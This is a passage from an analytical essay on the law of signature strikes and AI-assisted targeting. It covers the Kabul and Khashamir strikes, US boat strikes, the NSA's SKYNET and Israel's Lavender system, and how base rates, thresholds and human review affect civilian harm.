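General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous", and officials cited a second explosion as a sign that the car had held a bomb. The *New York Times* then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews. On 17 September the Pentagon admitted that it had killed only civilians, and that the second explosion had probably come from a gas tank. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war, and nobody was punished.

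That legal finding is defensible. The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time, and if there had been a bomb, waiting might have led to dozens of deaths. But hours of surveillance did not protect Ahmadi, because the analysts interpreted each ambiguous stop in light of the original tip and then treated the stops as confirming it. They made this mistake themselves, without a program scoring him. It came to light quickly because reporters could reach his street, whereas they could seldom reach the site of a strike in Pakistan's tribal areas.

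### Bin Ali Jaber in the courts

Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer, spent more than a decade trying to get a court to rule on the deaths of his relatives. According to E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, his brother-in-law Salem, an imam, had preached against al-Qaeda in the village of Khashamir. When three young men demanded to see him, Salem feared they belonged to al-Qaeda, so he met them in the open with his relative Waleed, a policeman. A drone killed all five men on 29 August 2012.

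It was probably a signature strike, though the US government has never explained it. Even if all three visitors were fighters, Salem and Waleed were only meeting them. The visitors must have passed a checkpoint less than a kilometre away, and a military base was three kilometres away. So bin Ali Jaber asked why Yemeni forces had not arrested the visitors, or why the drone had not fired while they were alone. In 2014 a Yemeni security official gave a relative $100,000 in cash and said it came from the United States, but would not put that in writing.

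Bin Ali Jaber sued in the United States in 2015, seeking no money, only an apology and a declaration that the strike was unlawful. In June 2017 a federal appeals court held that the case raised a political question, which judges may not decide. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result, but called congressional oversight of drone strikes a "joke".

His German case concerned Ramstein, a US air base in Germany that relays drone signals. In March 2019 a higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia found weighty indications that at least some US strikes in Yemen broke international law, and held that Germany had to do more to stop unlawful use of the base. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling in November 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the resulting complaint on 15 July 2025.

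The Constitutional Court accepted that Germany may have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. The duty arises if there is a sufficient connection with German state authority and a serious danger that another state will systematically violate international law. The judges did not decide whether Ramstein provided that connection. They found no such danger, because the evidence did not show that the United States was using untenable criteria to tell lawful targets from civilians.

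This test is hard for a victim's family to meet. Proof that one strike was unlawful would not show a systematic violation, and a government with a broad but arguable view of membership can satisfy the court without meeting Melzer's standard. The court did not find that the strike on Khashamir was lawful, and after eleven years of litigation in two countries, no final judgment had decided whether it was.

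### The presidents' own rules

With courts unwilling to intervene, the main limits on signature strikes have come from presidents. The best known is Obama's near-certainty standard. Officials had to be nearly certain that a target was lawful, but they did not have to know his name, although people often remember the standard as the end of signature strikes. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) told agencies to use all reasonably available resources to identify a target, but also set out a procedure for attacking "terrorist targets other than identified" high-value terrorists. The Intercept (2016) noted that these targets could include a group of people behaving suspiciously.

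The standard therefore required stronger evidence of what a person had done, which is Heller's second question, but did not address the first, whether that conduct made the person a lawful target. An officer can be nearly certain that a man lends rooms to fighters and still be wrong to think that this makes him a target. The requirement of near certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt had the same gap. The guidance defined a non-combatant as someone whom the law does not allow the United States to attack, so the requirement became easier to meet as the government took a wider view of who may be attacked.

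The guidance was also easy to set aside. In 2016 the administration declared the Libyan city of Surt an "area of active hostilities", where the rules did not apply, and the Pentagon carried out 420 airstrikes there in a few months, according to Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8*. Donald Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. The *New York Times* later reported that plans for some countries under his rules kept the near-certainty standard for women and children but accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men. Joe Biden's memorandum of October 2022 again required near certainty, and it required the president's permission for strikes outside conventional war zones, as Kokotakis (2023) describes. Trump rescinded it on 30 January 2025 and restored his earlier rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

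Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* disputes that near certainty was only ever a policy, which a president could drop at will. It argues that, away from active war zones, the law of war may itself require something close to near certainty. This fits Melzer's view that the certainty required depends on the circumstances.

### The boat strikes

*Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023) treated signature strikes as mostly a past practice. But on 2 September 2025, the US military attacked a small boat in the Caribbean with 11 people aboard, beginning a campaign against alleged drug smugglers there and in the eastern Pacific. After about a year, CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) reported at least 231 deaths in 69 strikes.

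Trump said that the first people killed were "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, according to The Intercept (2026). But Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended a Pentagon briefing in October 2025, told The Intercept (2025) that officials said that across the campaign they "do not need to positively identify individuals" before a strike. They needed only to "prove a connection" to one of the targeted gangs, she said in remarks quoted in The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. Latin Times, citing CNN, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a similar account at a later briefing, explaining that the intelligence linked vessels to trafficking organisations but did not necessarily identify everyone aboard.

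The signature thus describes the boat but is applied to everyone aboard. *What to know about US military boat strikes* (Briceño, 2026) reports that Rubio has defended the process by saying that a legal officer rules on every strike. That review is a safeguard only if the officer applies the right test.

Even if the United States were at war with the gangs and every boat were carrying their cocaine, the signature would still fail Heller's first question. Smuggling raises money, and he classes financing with the activities that sustain a war without being part of the fighting. The United States drew a similar line in November 2015, when it bombed Islamic State's oil trucks in Syria. It treated the oil as a military target but dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run, because it thought they were probably civilians. The analysis would be different for a crew member who belonged to a gang's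 armed wing, but the officials did not claim to know that about each person on board.

The more basic objection is that no such war exists. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and has called the people it kills "unlawful combatants". Under the test the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal set out in 1995, an armed conflict with a non-state group requires protracted armed violence and a group organised enough to fight. Selling drugs may kill many people without being armed violence of that kind. Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign* states that the United States is not in an armed conflict with any of these groups. Vladeck, in *Five Questions About "Extrajudicial Killings"*, finds no obvious legal argument for the strikes.

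If the objection is right, better identification would not help the government much. Only the law of war lets a state kill someone because he belongs to the other side. Outside an armed conflict, the authorities may intentionally kill a suspected smuggler only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life from an imminent threat. They could arrest a confirmed gang member carrying cocaine by boat, as the Coast Guard had been doing for years, but they could not kill him if he posed no such threat.

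The White House's 2026 report justifies the boat strikes on the basis of the president's constitutional powers and the right of self-defence, without mentioning an armed conflict. Heyns, Akande and colleagues conclude in *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, as Heller does, that self-defence may justify using force in another state's territory but does not excuse a breach of the law of war or of the right to life. The strikes on al-Qaeda had a firmer basis, since the United States could at least point to a group that had attacked it and went on fighting. Groves (2013), in *Drone Strikes*, relied on the armed conflict with al-Qaeda as well as on self-defence.

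Part of the first attack would be unlawful even in a war. According to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that represents relatives of people killed in the campaign, two men survived the first missile and clung to the wreckage for about 45 minutes before another strike killed them. An official told The Intercept that Admiral Frank Bradley, who gave the order, did not regard the men's waving as a surrender. But the law of war protects shipwrecked people who refrain from hostile acts, whether or not they surrender.

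The government's full legal argument is in a secret Justice Department opinion. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), a federal judge in New York found on 30 September 2026 that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its effective law on the strikes. He ordered the government to give him a copy so that he could decide whether to release it. In November, sixteen Ecuadorian fishers sued over a drone strike they survived. They also accuse the United States of kidnapping and torture, and argue in their lawsuit that there is no armed conflict that could justify attacking the boats (Wilkins, *Ecuadorian Fishers Who Survived ‘Manifestly Unlawful’ US Boat Strikes Sue Trump Admin*, 2026).

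## What an algorithm's score says about a person

The officials who ran signature strikes could describe their signatures in words, such as armed men getting into pickup trucks. A machine-learning model derives a pattern from examples of known fighters, and that pattern may combine hundreds of small facts about how people use their phones. Heller asks of any signature whether a person who fits it would be a lawful target. That question is hard to answer when nobody has described the pattern in words.

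### From resemblance to a number

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Israel's Unit 8200 explained a tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool used positive unlabeled learning. Analysts label the known members and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the program identifies characteristics more common among the labelled people than in the rest of the population. It then ranks the unlabelled people by how closely they match those characteristics. Most unlabelled people are civilians and a few are undiscovered members, but the program has no confirmed examples of civilians.

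Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is a little harsh, since resemblance is some evidence, and invented figures can show how strong it can be. Suppose 80% of a group's members phone other known members, compared with 8% of other adults, and 60% of members change SIM cards often, compared with 12% of other adults. Yusuf, the generator repairman, does both. The first habit is ten times as common among members and the second is five times as common, so if the two habits are independent, the combination is 50 times as common.

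Even with this evidence, he may well not be a member, because members are rare. If 30,000 of the region's 1,100,000 adults belong to the group, there are about 36 non-members for every member. Evidence that is 50 times as common among members as among non-members raises the odds from 1 to 36 to 50 to 36, a probability of about 58%. That figure is too high if the habits are not independent. For example, a repairman with many customers makes a lot of calls, so he speaks to more members and uses up more prepaid cards. The calculation treats these habits as separate pieces of evidence, although both result from his work.

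Developers can calibrate a model so that its scores match real frequencies, meaning that 83% of the people who score 0.83 are members. To do this, an army needs a large sample of people whose true status it knows, including civilians in realistic proportions. Without that sample, Yusuf's 0.83 shows very little except that he resembles known members more than someone who scores 0.70 does.

### The arithmetic of a target list

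We assume that everyone outside the group, among the same 1,100,000 adults, is a civilian. If the army sets a high threshold, the system finds 90% of members and wrongly marks 1% of civilians. If the army lowers the threshold, the system finds 97% of members but wrongly marks 3% of civilians.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Added by lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members listed | 27,000 | 29,100 | 2,100 |
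| Civilians listed | 10,700 | 32,100 | 21,400 |
| Total listed | 37,700 | 61,200 | 23,500 |
| Members as a share of the total | 72% | 48% | 9% |

The bottom row gives the precision of each list. If *b* is the base rate (the share of the population that belongs to the group), *s* the share of members that the system finds, and *f* the false positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly marks), then

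precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 30,000 divided by 1,100,000, or about 2.7%. More than a quarter of the people on the stricter list are civilians, even though the false positive rate is only 1%, because the civilian population is 36 times the size of the group.

The last column is the most troubling because the army adds about ten civilians for every additional member when it lowers the threshold. When a commander runs out of targets and asks for more, he adds people whose scores fall between the two thresholds, and each has a 9% chance of being a member. An officer who knows only that the longer list is 48% right may assume that everyone on it has roughly an even chance.

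Overall accuracy, the share of people whom a system classifies correctly, hides the problem. With the higher threshold, the system misclassifies 13,700 of 1,100,000 people, including the 3,000 members it misses, so it is almost 99% accurate, but a program that listed nobody would still be 97% accurate.

Precision also changes when the army uses the same system somewhere else. If the region had only 3,000 members, the stricter setting would list 2,700 of them and 10,970 civilians, so only one person in five on the list would be a member, even though the software's error rates would be the same. An army that tests a system in a stronghold of the group therefore can't assume the same precision in a town where the group has few members.

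### Why the real rates are hard to know

In a real war, the army has to estimate *s* and *f*. To measure the share of members that a system finds, it needs confirmed members whose data was not used to train the system. The army usually has few of these, and they may differ from the members it has never found. If the army knows mainly about commanders and members who are careless with their phones, the system may find nearly all of those and miss the more careful members.

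Measuring the false positive rate requires people confirmed to be civilians. Testers often use random members of the public instead and assume that none belongs to the group. If some do, the test counts correct detections as mistakes and makes the system look worse than it is. Other wrong labels can make it look better than it is, as with the payroll that included teachers.

The score often describes a phone rather than a person. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may suddenly change numbers or devices. If a fighter's son takes over his father's phone, months of his father's suspicious calls can count toward the son's score.

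People's habits also change in war. Suppose that bombing and power cuts lead half of all civilians to change SIM cards often, while the share of members who do so stays at 60%. The habit is now only 1.2 times as common among members as among civilians, and the probability that Yusuf is a member falls from 58% to about 25%, though his own behaviour hasn't changed. A model trained on pre-war records would still give him the old score.

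A system can also mistake members' relatives and colleagues for members, because they resemble members for innocent reasons. A fighter's brother may share his address, his family chat group and many of his contacts. A random sample of the public contains few fighters' brothers, so a system can do very well in a test on such a sample and still repeatedly misidentify brothers as members.

The Israeli army could learn from its strikes in Gaza by finding out afterwards whom it had killed. IEMed (2025), a yearbook article from a Mediterranean research institute, lists a lack of such assessments among the concerns about Israel's use of AI there.

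### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced most of these problems when it tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides dated June 2012 that describe the agency's method. The analysts had the phone identities of seven couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to search about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan for people who used phones in similar ways.

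They used metadata, the records of where and when people use their phones, to compare 80 features of travel and calling. They deliberately did not trace who had called the known couriers, so someone could get a high score without ever having been in contact with a suspect.

To test the method, the analysts held back one courier, trained the program on the other six, and checked whether it could find the held-back courier among 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They repeated this for each courier and treated all the random phones as belonging to innocent people. The results table in the ACLU's copy of the slides gives false alarm rates at the setting that missed half the couriers. The rate was 20% for a simple comparison with the couriers' average behaviour and 0.18% for a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees. The random forest's rate fell to 0.008% after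 the analysts added more phones to the training data.

These figures are based on very few cases. With seven couriers, one success or failure changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and 0.008% of 100,000 phones is eight phones. The additional training data is also doubtful. Analysts took phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns, so the program learned partly from the analysts' idea of how a courier travels.

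Even if the rates were right, most phones on the lists would not belong to couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that a rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones produces about 99,000 false alarms. At 0.008% there would still be 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers (an invented number) and the program found half of them, only about one phone in 90 on the shorter list would belong to a courier.

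Of the 500 phones the program scored highest, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, whereas a random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one. This suggests the program could help analysts decide where to look next, although a phone under surveillance belongs to a suspect, who may not be a courier. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, and the slide lists him as working for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to meet militants may move around much as their couriers do.

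Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes another criticism, from the statistician Patrick Ball. He said that if the NSA tested the program on the same records it had used for training, its assessment of the program was "ridiculously optimistic". According to the slides, this does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts held each one back from the training data when testing the program on that courier. It is unclear from the slides whether the analysts also left the random phones used in training out of the test.

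Nobody has established that the United States used SKYNET to choose people for drone strikes. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* raises the possibility in its title, and SC Magazine disputed it. According to Popular Science, outsiders don't know whether the NSA refined, abandoned or kept using the program. The slides are good evidence of how such a system performs when its targets are extremely rare, but they don't show what happened to anyone on its lists.

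### Lavender, according to six officers

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reports direct testimony about strikes in Gaza from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that in earlier wars the military reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, and officers had to build a case against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed software to find them.

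According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham does not have a full list of its features, but he cites a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 that describes a very similar "target machine". The book's examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The commander wrote that people choose the features at first and the machine later finds its own.

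Officers set the rating at which someone became a potential target, and they changed it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, superiors shouted for more and "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

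About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, analysts checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found it 90% accurate. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The 10% error is the share of listed people who were wrongly listed, which corresponds to a precision of 90% and is different from the false positive rate in the invented example. On a list of 37,000, a 10% error would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed.

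The 90% figure may not have applied to the whole list. Abraham describes the check in one passage as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but says in another that the remaining 10% did not belong to its military wing. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll would count as a correct identification under the first description but not the second. The figure also held only for the threshold that the analysts tested, and lowering the threshold normally reduces precision. Finally, a list of 37,000 that is 90% correct must contain 33,300 real members. If the armed groups had 30,000 members in all, at most 81% of the list could have been correct, even if Lavender had identified every member.

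The officers said the remaining check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings had no women. An officer could do this by listening to a voice on the phone. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and described himself as a "stamp of approval". The check would catch the error if a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

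B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". This is a serious argument, since a program applies the same rule to everyone and does not grieve. But if commanders lowered the threshold whenever they wanted more targets, their mood still affected who was on the list.

### Where's Daddy?

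A strike requires a location, which a rating does not provide. According to Abraham, the military used several tracking programs to find people, including one called "Where's Daddy?" Officers put in names from the list, and the program tracked those people and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. The sources said homes were easier to link to people than other places were, so the military often bombed suspected junior members at home at night, with their families.

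At first, officers loaded several thousand people into these programs, including members of Hamas's elite force and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said they later added everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

Three sources said the military used only unguided bombs against junior members, to save expensive bombs. Two said that in the first weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. The military accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. By comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a low-level commander in that campaign was typically zero.

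Lavender's errors make these limits worse. Suppose 90% of the list was right and the limit was 15. In 100 strikes on supposed junior members, about ten would hit the home of a man who was not one. The limit would have allowed those ten strikes to kill 160 people, including the ten men, with no fighter among the intended targets. (Fifteen was a maximum, so the actual number could have been much lower.)

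The officers' accounts do not fully agree on timing. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two. Others said that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and that everyone it had marked was added a few weeks later. They may have seen different parts of the operation. The difference affects how many strikes depended on Lavender's ratings. The 37,000 were potential targets, and Abraham does not claim that Israel attacked all of them.

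### Israel's reply

The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike. The military also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that the clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided.

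In a longer reply, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) repeats that Lavender is a "general-purpose database" and can't be the sole basis for identifying a target. A trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The military says its tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error.

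Much of this describes what the rules require, whereas Abraham's sources described what they did. An army can require every analyst to check targets independently while some analysts only listen to a voice for 20 seconds. But the military's denial that it uses prediction directly contradicts the sources, and its own officers' statements make that denial hard to accept. In the 2023 presentation, the Unit 8200 official described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that his tool was Lavender or relied on the same technology.

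### What other reporting adds

The strongest corroboration came from a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. Three people familiar with the systems told the *Post* that Lavender scored each person's likelihood of being a militant. They named many of the same features, including shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone number. Two people said the military reduced the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction.

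The *Post* also supports the claim that the only check was whether a target was male, but says this happened "at certain times". Analysts at the military's target centre took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. B.'s figure of 20 seconds therefore can't apply to every strike on someone Lavender marked. For the number of civilian deaths accepted per low-level member, the *Post* cites figures of about 15 from the Israeli group Breaking the Silence and 20 from the *New York Times*.

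Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but could not confirm its technical details. It also could not document when and where the military used any of these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly says that nobody can fully assess +972's claims without access to the systems. It nevertheless judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

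Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the military and the officers may both be telling the truth. On his account, the military correctly describes tools it designed to organise intelligence, and the officers describe how people used them under pressure after 7 October. He calculates from the military's announcements that it struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, and guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty to review them. But that would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, and those strikes came before the reported approval to rely on Lavender's lists.

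Cox, a former military lawyer, replies to Elliott that lawyers need not review every target, and that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed. He thinks it just as reasonable to believe that the military cares about the law and used technology to comply with it. His warning about sources is fair, but it has less force now that the *Post* has described the same scoring and the same weakening of checks, after interviewing more than a dozen people and obtaining documents. The evidence for the 90% figure and the total of 37,000 still comes mainly from the officers who spoke to Abraham.

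### Wrong people, too much doubt, too little checking

Critics make three legal objections to Lavender that are easily confused. They say that it marked people who were not lawful targets, that its ratings left too much doubt about individuals, and that officers did too little to verify those ratings. An army could fix any one of these problems without fixing the other two.

| Person on the list | What is wrong | What would help |
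|---|---|---|
| A civil defence worker, correctly identified as one | He belongs to a protected class | A narrower definition of "operative" |
| A repairman whose calls resemble a fighter's | The evidence leaves too much doubt | Evidence of what he does, or leaving him off the list |
| A son who carries his father's old phone | Nobody checked who was using it | A check of the user's identity before the strike |

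Greater accuracy would not help civilians whom the target category itself includes, such as the teachers on the payroll. Israel's published procedure allows attacks only on members of organised armed groups and people taking a direct part in hostilities. Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that the reported widening of the term "Hamas operative" undermined the principle of distinction. Human Rights Watch says that Israel has also banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations. A model trained on labels that broad could mark people whose work had nothing to do with fighting.

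The military could answer this objection by publishing the definition of "operative" it used to train Lavender. It has said how analysts must define a target, but not whom it counted as an operative in the training data.

The objection about doubt applies even if the definition was correct. One of Abraham's sources said that mistakes were "treated statistically", so an officer could proceed without being sure about a particular man. Yet the presumption of civilian status protects each person separately. A list that is 90% right on average may include people at the bottom who are very unlikely to be members, as the invented example shows. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, question treating the required certainty as one fixed threshold. But even a flexible standard hardly helps the military when the suspect is asleep at home, as in Yusuf's case.

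Andersin says that checking a target's sex could never by itself satisfy the principle of distinction. The *Post*'s reporting that some analysts could spend five hours on a recommendation supports her. If that is right, it was feasible, for at least some targets, to do far more than listen to a voice. Of the objections, this is also the one the military's denial answers most directly, because the denial relies on review by an independent analyst. If an analyst did examine each person's role, he could also have removed the civil defence worker and the repairman from the list.

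David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. Most of the reported failures fit that description, because people chose the labels, lowered the threshold and cut the checks. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss a harsher assessment, which found that Lavender itself violates the law of war. The two views overlap because the labels and the threshold are human rules that become part of the system.

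Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Each file could show a name, a rating and an officer's approval without showing that the threshold had been higher the day before.

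## Checking a target before attack

An officer's approval protects civilians only if someone has checked what the officer is approving. Article 57 and its customary equivalent require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. How much checking this requires depends on what "feasible" means.

### What an army may call too costly

Lawyers usually define "feasible" in the Protocol as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. According to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, this makes the duty to verify unusual, because an army can argue that a particular check is too burdensome, a defence it doesn't have for breaking the ban on attacking homes. Checks slow an operation down, tie up analysts and aircraft, put troops at risk and let some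 real targets escape. Wolf counts a check as feasible, and therefore compulsory, when the harm to civilians that it prevents outweighs these military disadvantages. An army may skip a check that fails this test, but the attack must still satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality.

The commander makes this judgment first, using what he knows at the time, but a court or an investigator can later ask whether a reasonable commander would have judged the same way. The duty arguably applies not only to the officer who opens Yusuf's file but also to whoever decided that one analyst could handle a hundred files a day. That person was also planning attacks, and probably had months to think about it. The experts who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that commanders must direct their forces "to use available technical means to properly identify targets", a duty that also covers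 how the work is organized.

### Wolf's stages

Wolf divides the use of decision-support software into stages and argues that the duty applies at every stage, since carelessness at one can undo careful work at the others. He imagines an army that gathers excellent evidence that a factory is a military objective, then makes its pilots bomb from so high that they hit a similar factory instead. In 1999, NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken it for another building.

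The stages in this table are Wolf's, and the entries apply them to Yusuf and his neighbours.

| Stage | What the army decides | A possible precaution | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which groups of people it may attack | A lawyer approves the definition of "member" that the labellers use | Fewer people qualify, and labellers need evidence of each person's role |
| Method of classification | Whether software, people or both sort members from civilians | Analysts do the sorting if they make fewer mistakes | Fewer files a day, or more staff |
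| Features | Which facts count as signs of membership | Testers measure the errors and replace features that catch repairmen | Delay and more computing |
| Classification | Whether Yusuf is a member | A reviewer looks for a fact that the program did not use | Time on each file, and some fighters wrongly rejected |
| Identification and location | Whether Yusuf is the person in the flat | Someone confirms who is carrying the phone | Surveillance aircraft, and the target may leave |

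The captured payroll suggests that software can affect legal qualification more than Wolf thinks. Wolf expects little change because people still decide which groups the army may attack. But an analyst in a hurry who labels teachers on the payroll as members of such a group changes the category of target, and may do so without any lawyer knowing.

For the second stage, Wolf sees no inherent reason why software must make more mistakes than people. If it makes fewer, an army that cares about civilians has a reason to prefer it. He focuses mostly on the features. Some features, such as firing a rocket, are facts that make a person a target. Most are proxies, which only tend to accompany those facts. Even a uniform is a proxy, since a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the army, not because of his clothes. In a war between regular armies, however, a uniform is such a good proxy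 that no other is needed. Armed groups without uniforms leave only weak proxies, such as frequent changes of phone, so a program has to combine many of them. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten of a set of weak features has a 90% probability of being a target. With nine, the probability is 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it may be 70%.

Wolf supposes that a perfect match is right 99% of the time but that only half of the real targets match perfectly. A commander could lower the threshold to find more of the other half, but Wolf wants the commander to first estimate how many more fighters this would identify and how many more mistakes it would cause.

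The basic precaution is to find out how often the list is wrong. (Wolf calls this the rate of false positives, but in these examples he means the share of wrong names on the list.) Suppose better features would halve the errors on a list of 1,000 people. The improvement would spare 100 people if 200 names are wrong, but only five if ten are wrong. On Wolf's reasoning, it may be required in the first case and optional in the second, even if the military disadvantage is the same. If nobody corrects a very high error rate, using the system at all may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

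This reasoning also implies, though Wolf does not say so, that the more an army uses a program, the harder it is to argue that a one-off improvement is too expensive. On a list of 20,000 names, even a 1% error rate puts 200 civilians at risk, yet better features cost little more to develop than they would for a list of 1,000. An army that has never measured its errors also can't know that reducing them isn't worth the trouble.

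Identification needs a separate check because a system like Lavender requires the army to answer two questions, while a soldier in ordinary fighting usually has to answer only one. The soldier either sees an enemy uniform, and it doesn't matter who is wearing it, or is looking for a particular man and has to recognise him. With Lavender, the army first infers from records that Yusuf is a member, and later has to establish that the person in the third-floor flat is Yusuf. Wolf notes that current targeting procedures don't distinguish the two steps.

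### What a reviewer can catch

In Wolf's view, the reviewer's job is to find the civilians whom the program has wrongly listed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and the reviewer catches 30 of them, leaving 70 civilians on the list. If he also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 fighters, the army loses 45 targets, which is one drawback of the check.

The reviewer can ask whether a file looks right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the program's whole calculation in the time that military operations usually allow, so the answer rests on judgment, or even gut feeling. The reviewer can also add a fact that the program has not used, but this works only if the fact separates the wrong people from the right ones. The reported 20-second check on Lavender's targets added the fact that the target was a man, which is also true of Yusuf and about half of all civilians.

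A second piece of evidence is useful if it could have contradicted the first. If the reviewer rereads the same call records that the program flagged, he will probably find Yusuf's calls suspicious too. Drone footage of Yusuf carrying a toolbox to a broken generator could change his mind. So could an informant who knows Yusuf, unless the informant only repeats that Yusuf talks to the fighters, which the army already knew. Counting sources can therefore mislead, because three reports that all began with one wrongly registered SIM card are a single piece of evidence.

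People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew believed it, although a fighter is half the size. Automation bias explains only part of the mistake, because the crew trusted the system when it confirmed what they feared but overlooked other data from it. The system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

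A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the program. Wolf describes a program trained on data from a place where nearly all the fighters belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. If an army uses the program where civilians belong to the fighters' ethnic group, the program may treat their dress and appearance as signs that they are fighters. A reviewer who knows only the first place could easily agree.

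The ICRC addressed these problems in a 2024 report with the Geneva Academy, a law institute, and again in its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It mainly recommends that software support the people who decide on the use of force, not replace them. They have to verify the target themselves by checking the program's output against other information. Wolf, who draws on both documents, adds that armies can choose suitable reviewers, train them to spot biased proposals, and limit their hours. These measures are sensible, but more time helps only if the reviewer has something new to examine, such as a recent photograph, and not just the same call log.

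Israel's military says its analysts must examine every target independently. Even if they do, the same review lets through more mistakes when software proposes more targets and a larger share of them are wrong. Suppose analysts used to propose 100 people as targets, five of them wrongly, and a program now proposes 1,000, 100 of them wrongly. A review that catches 70% of the mistakes would have missed one or two before and would miss 30 now.

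### A target every three minutes

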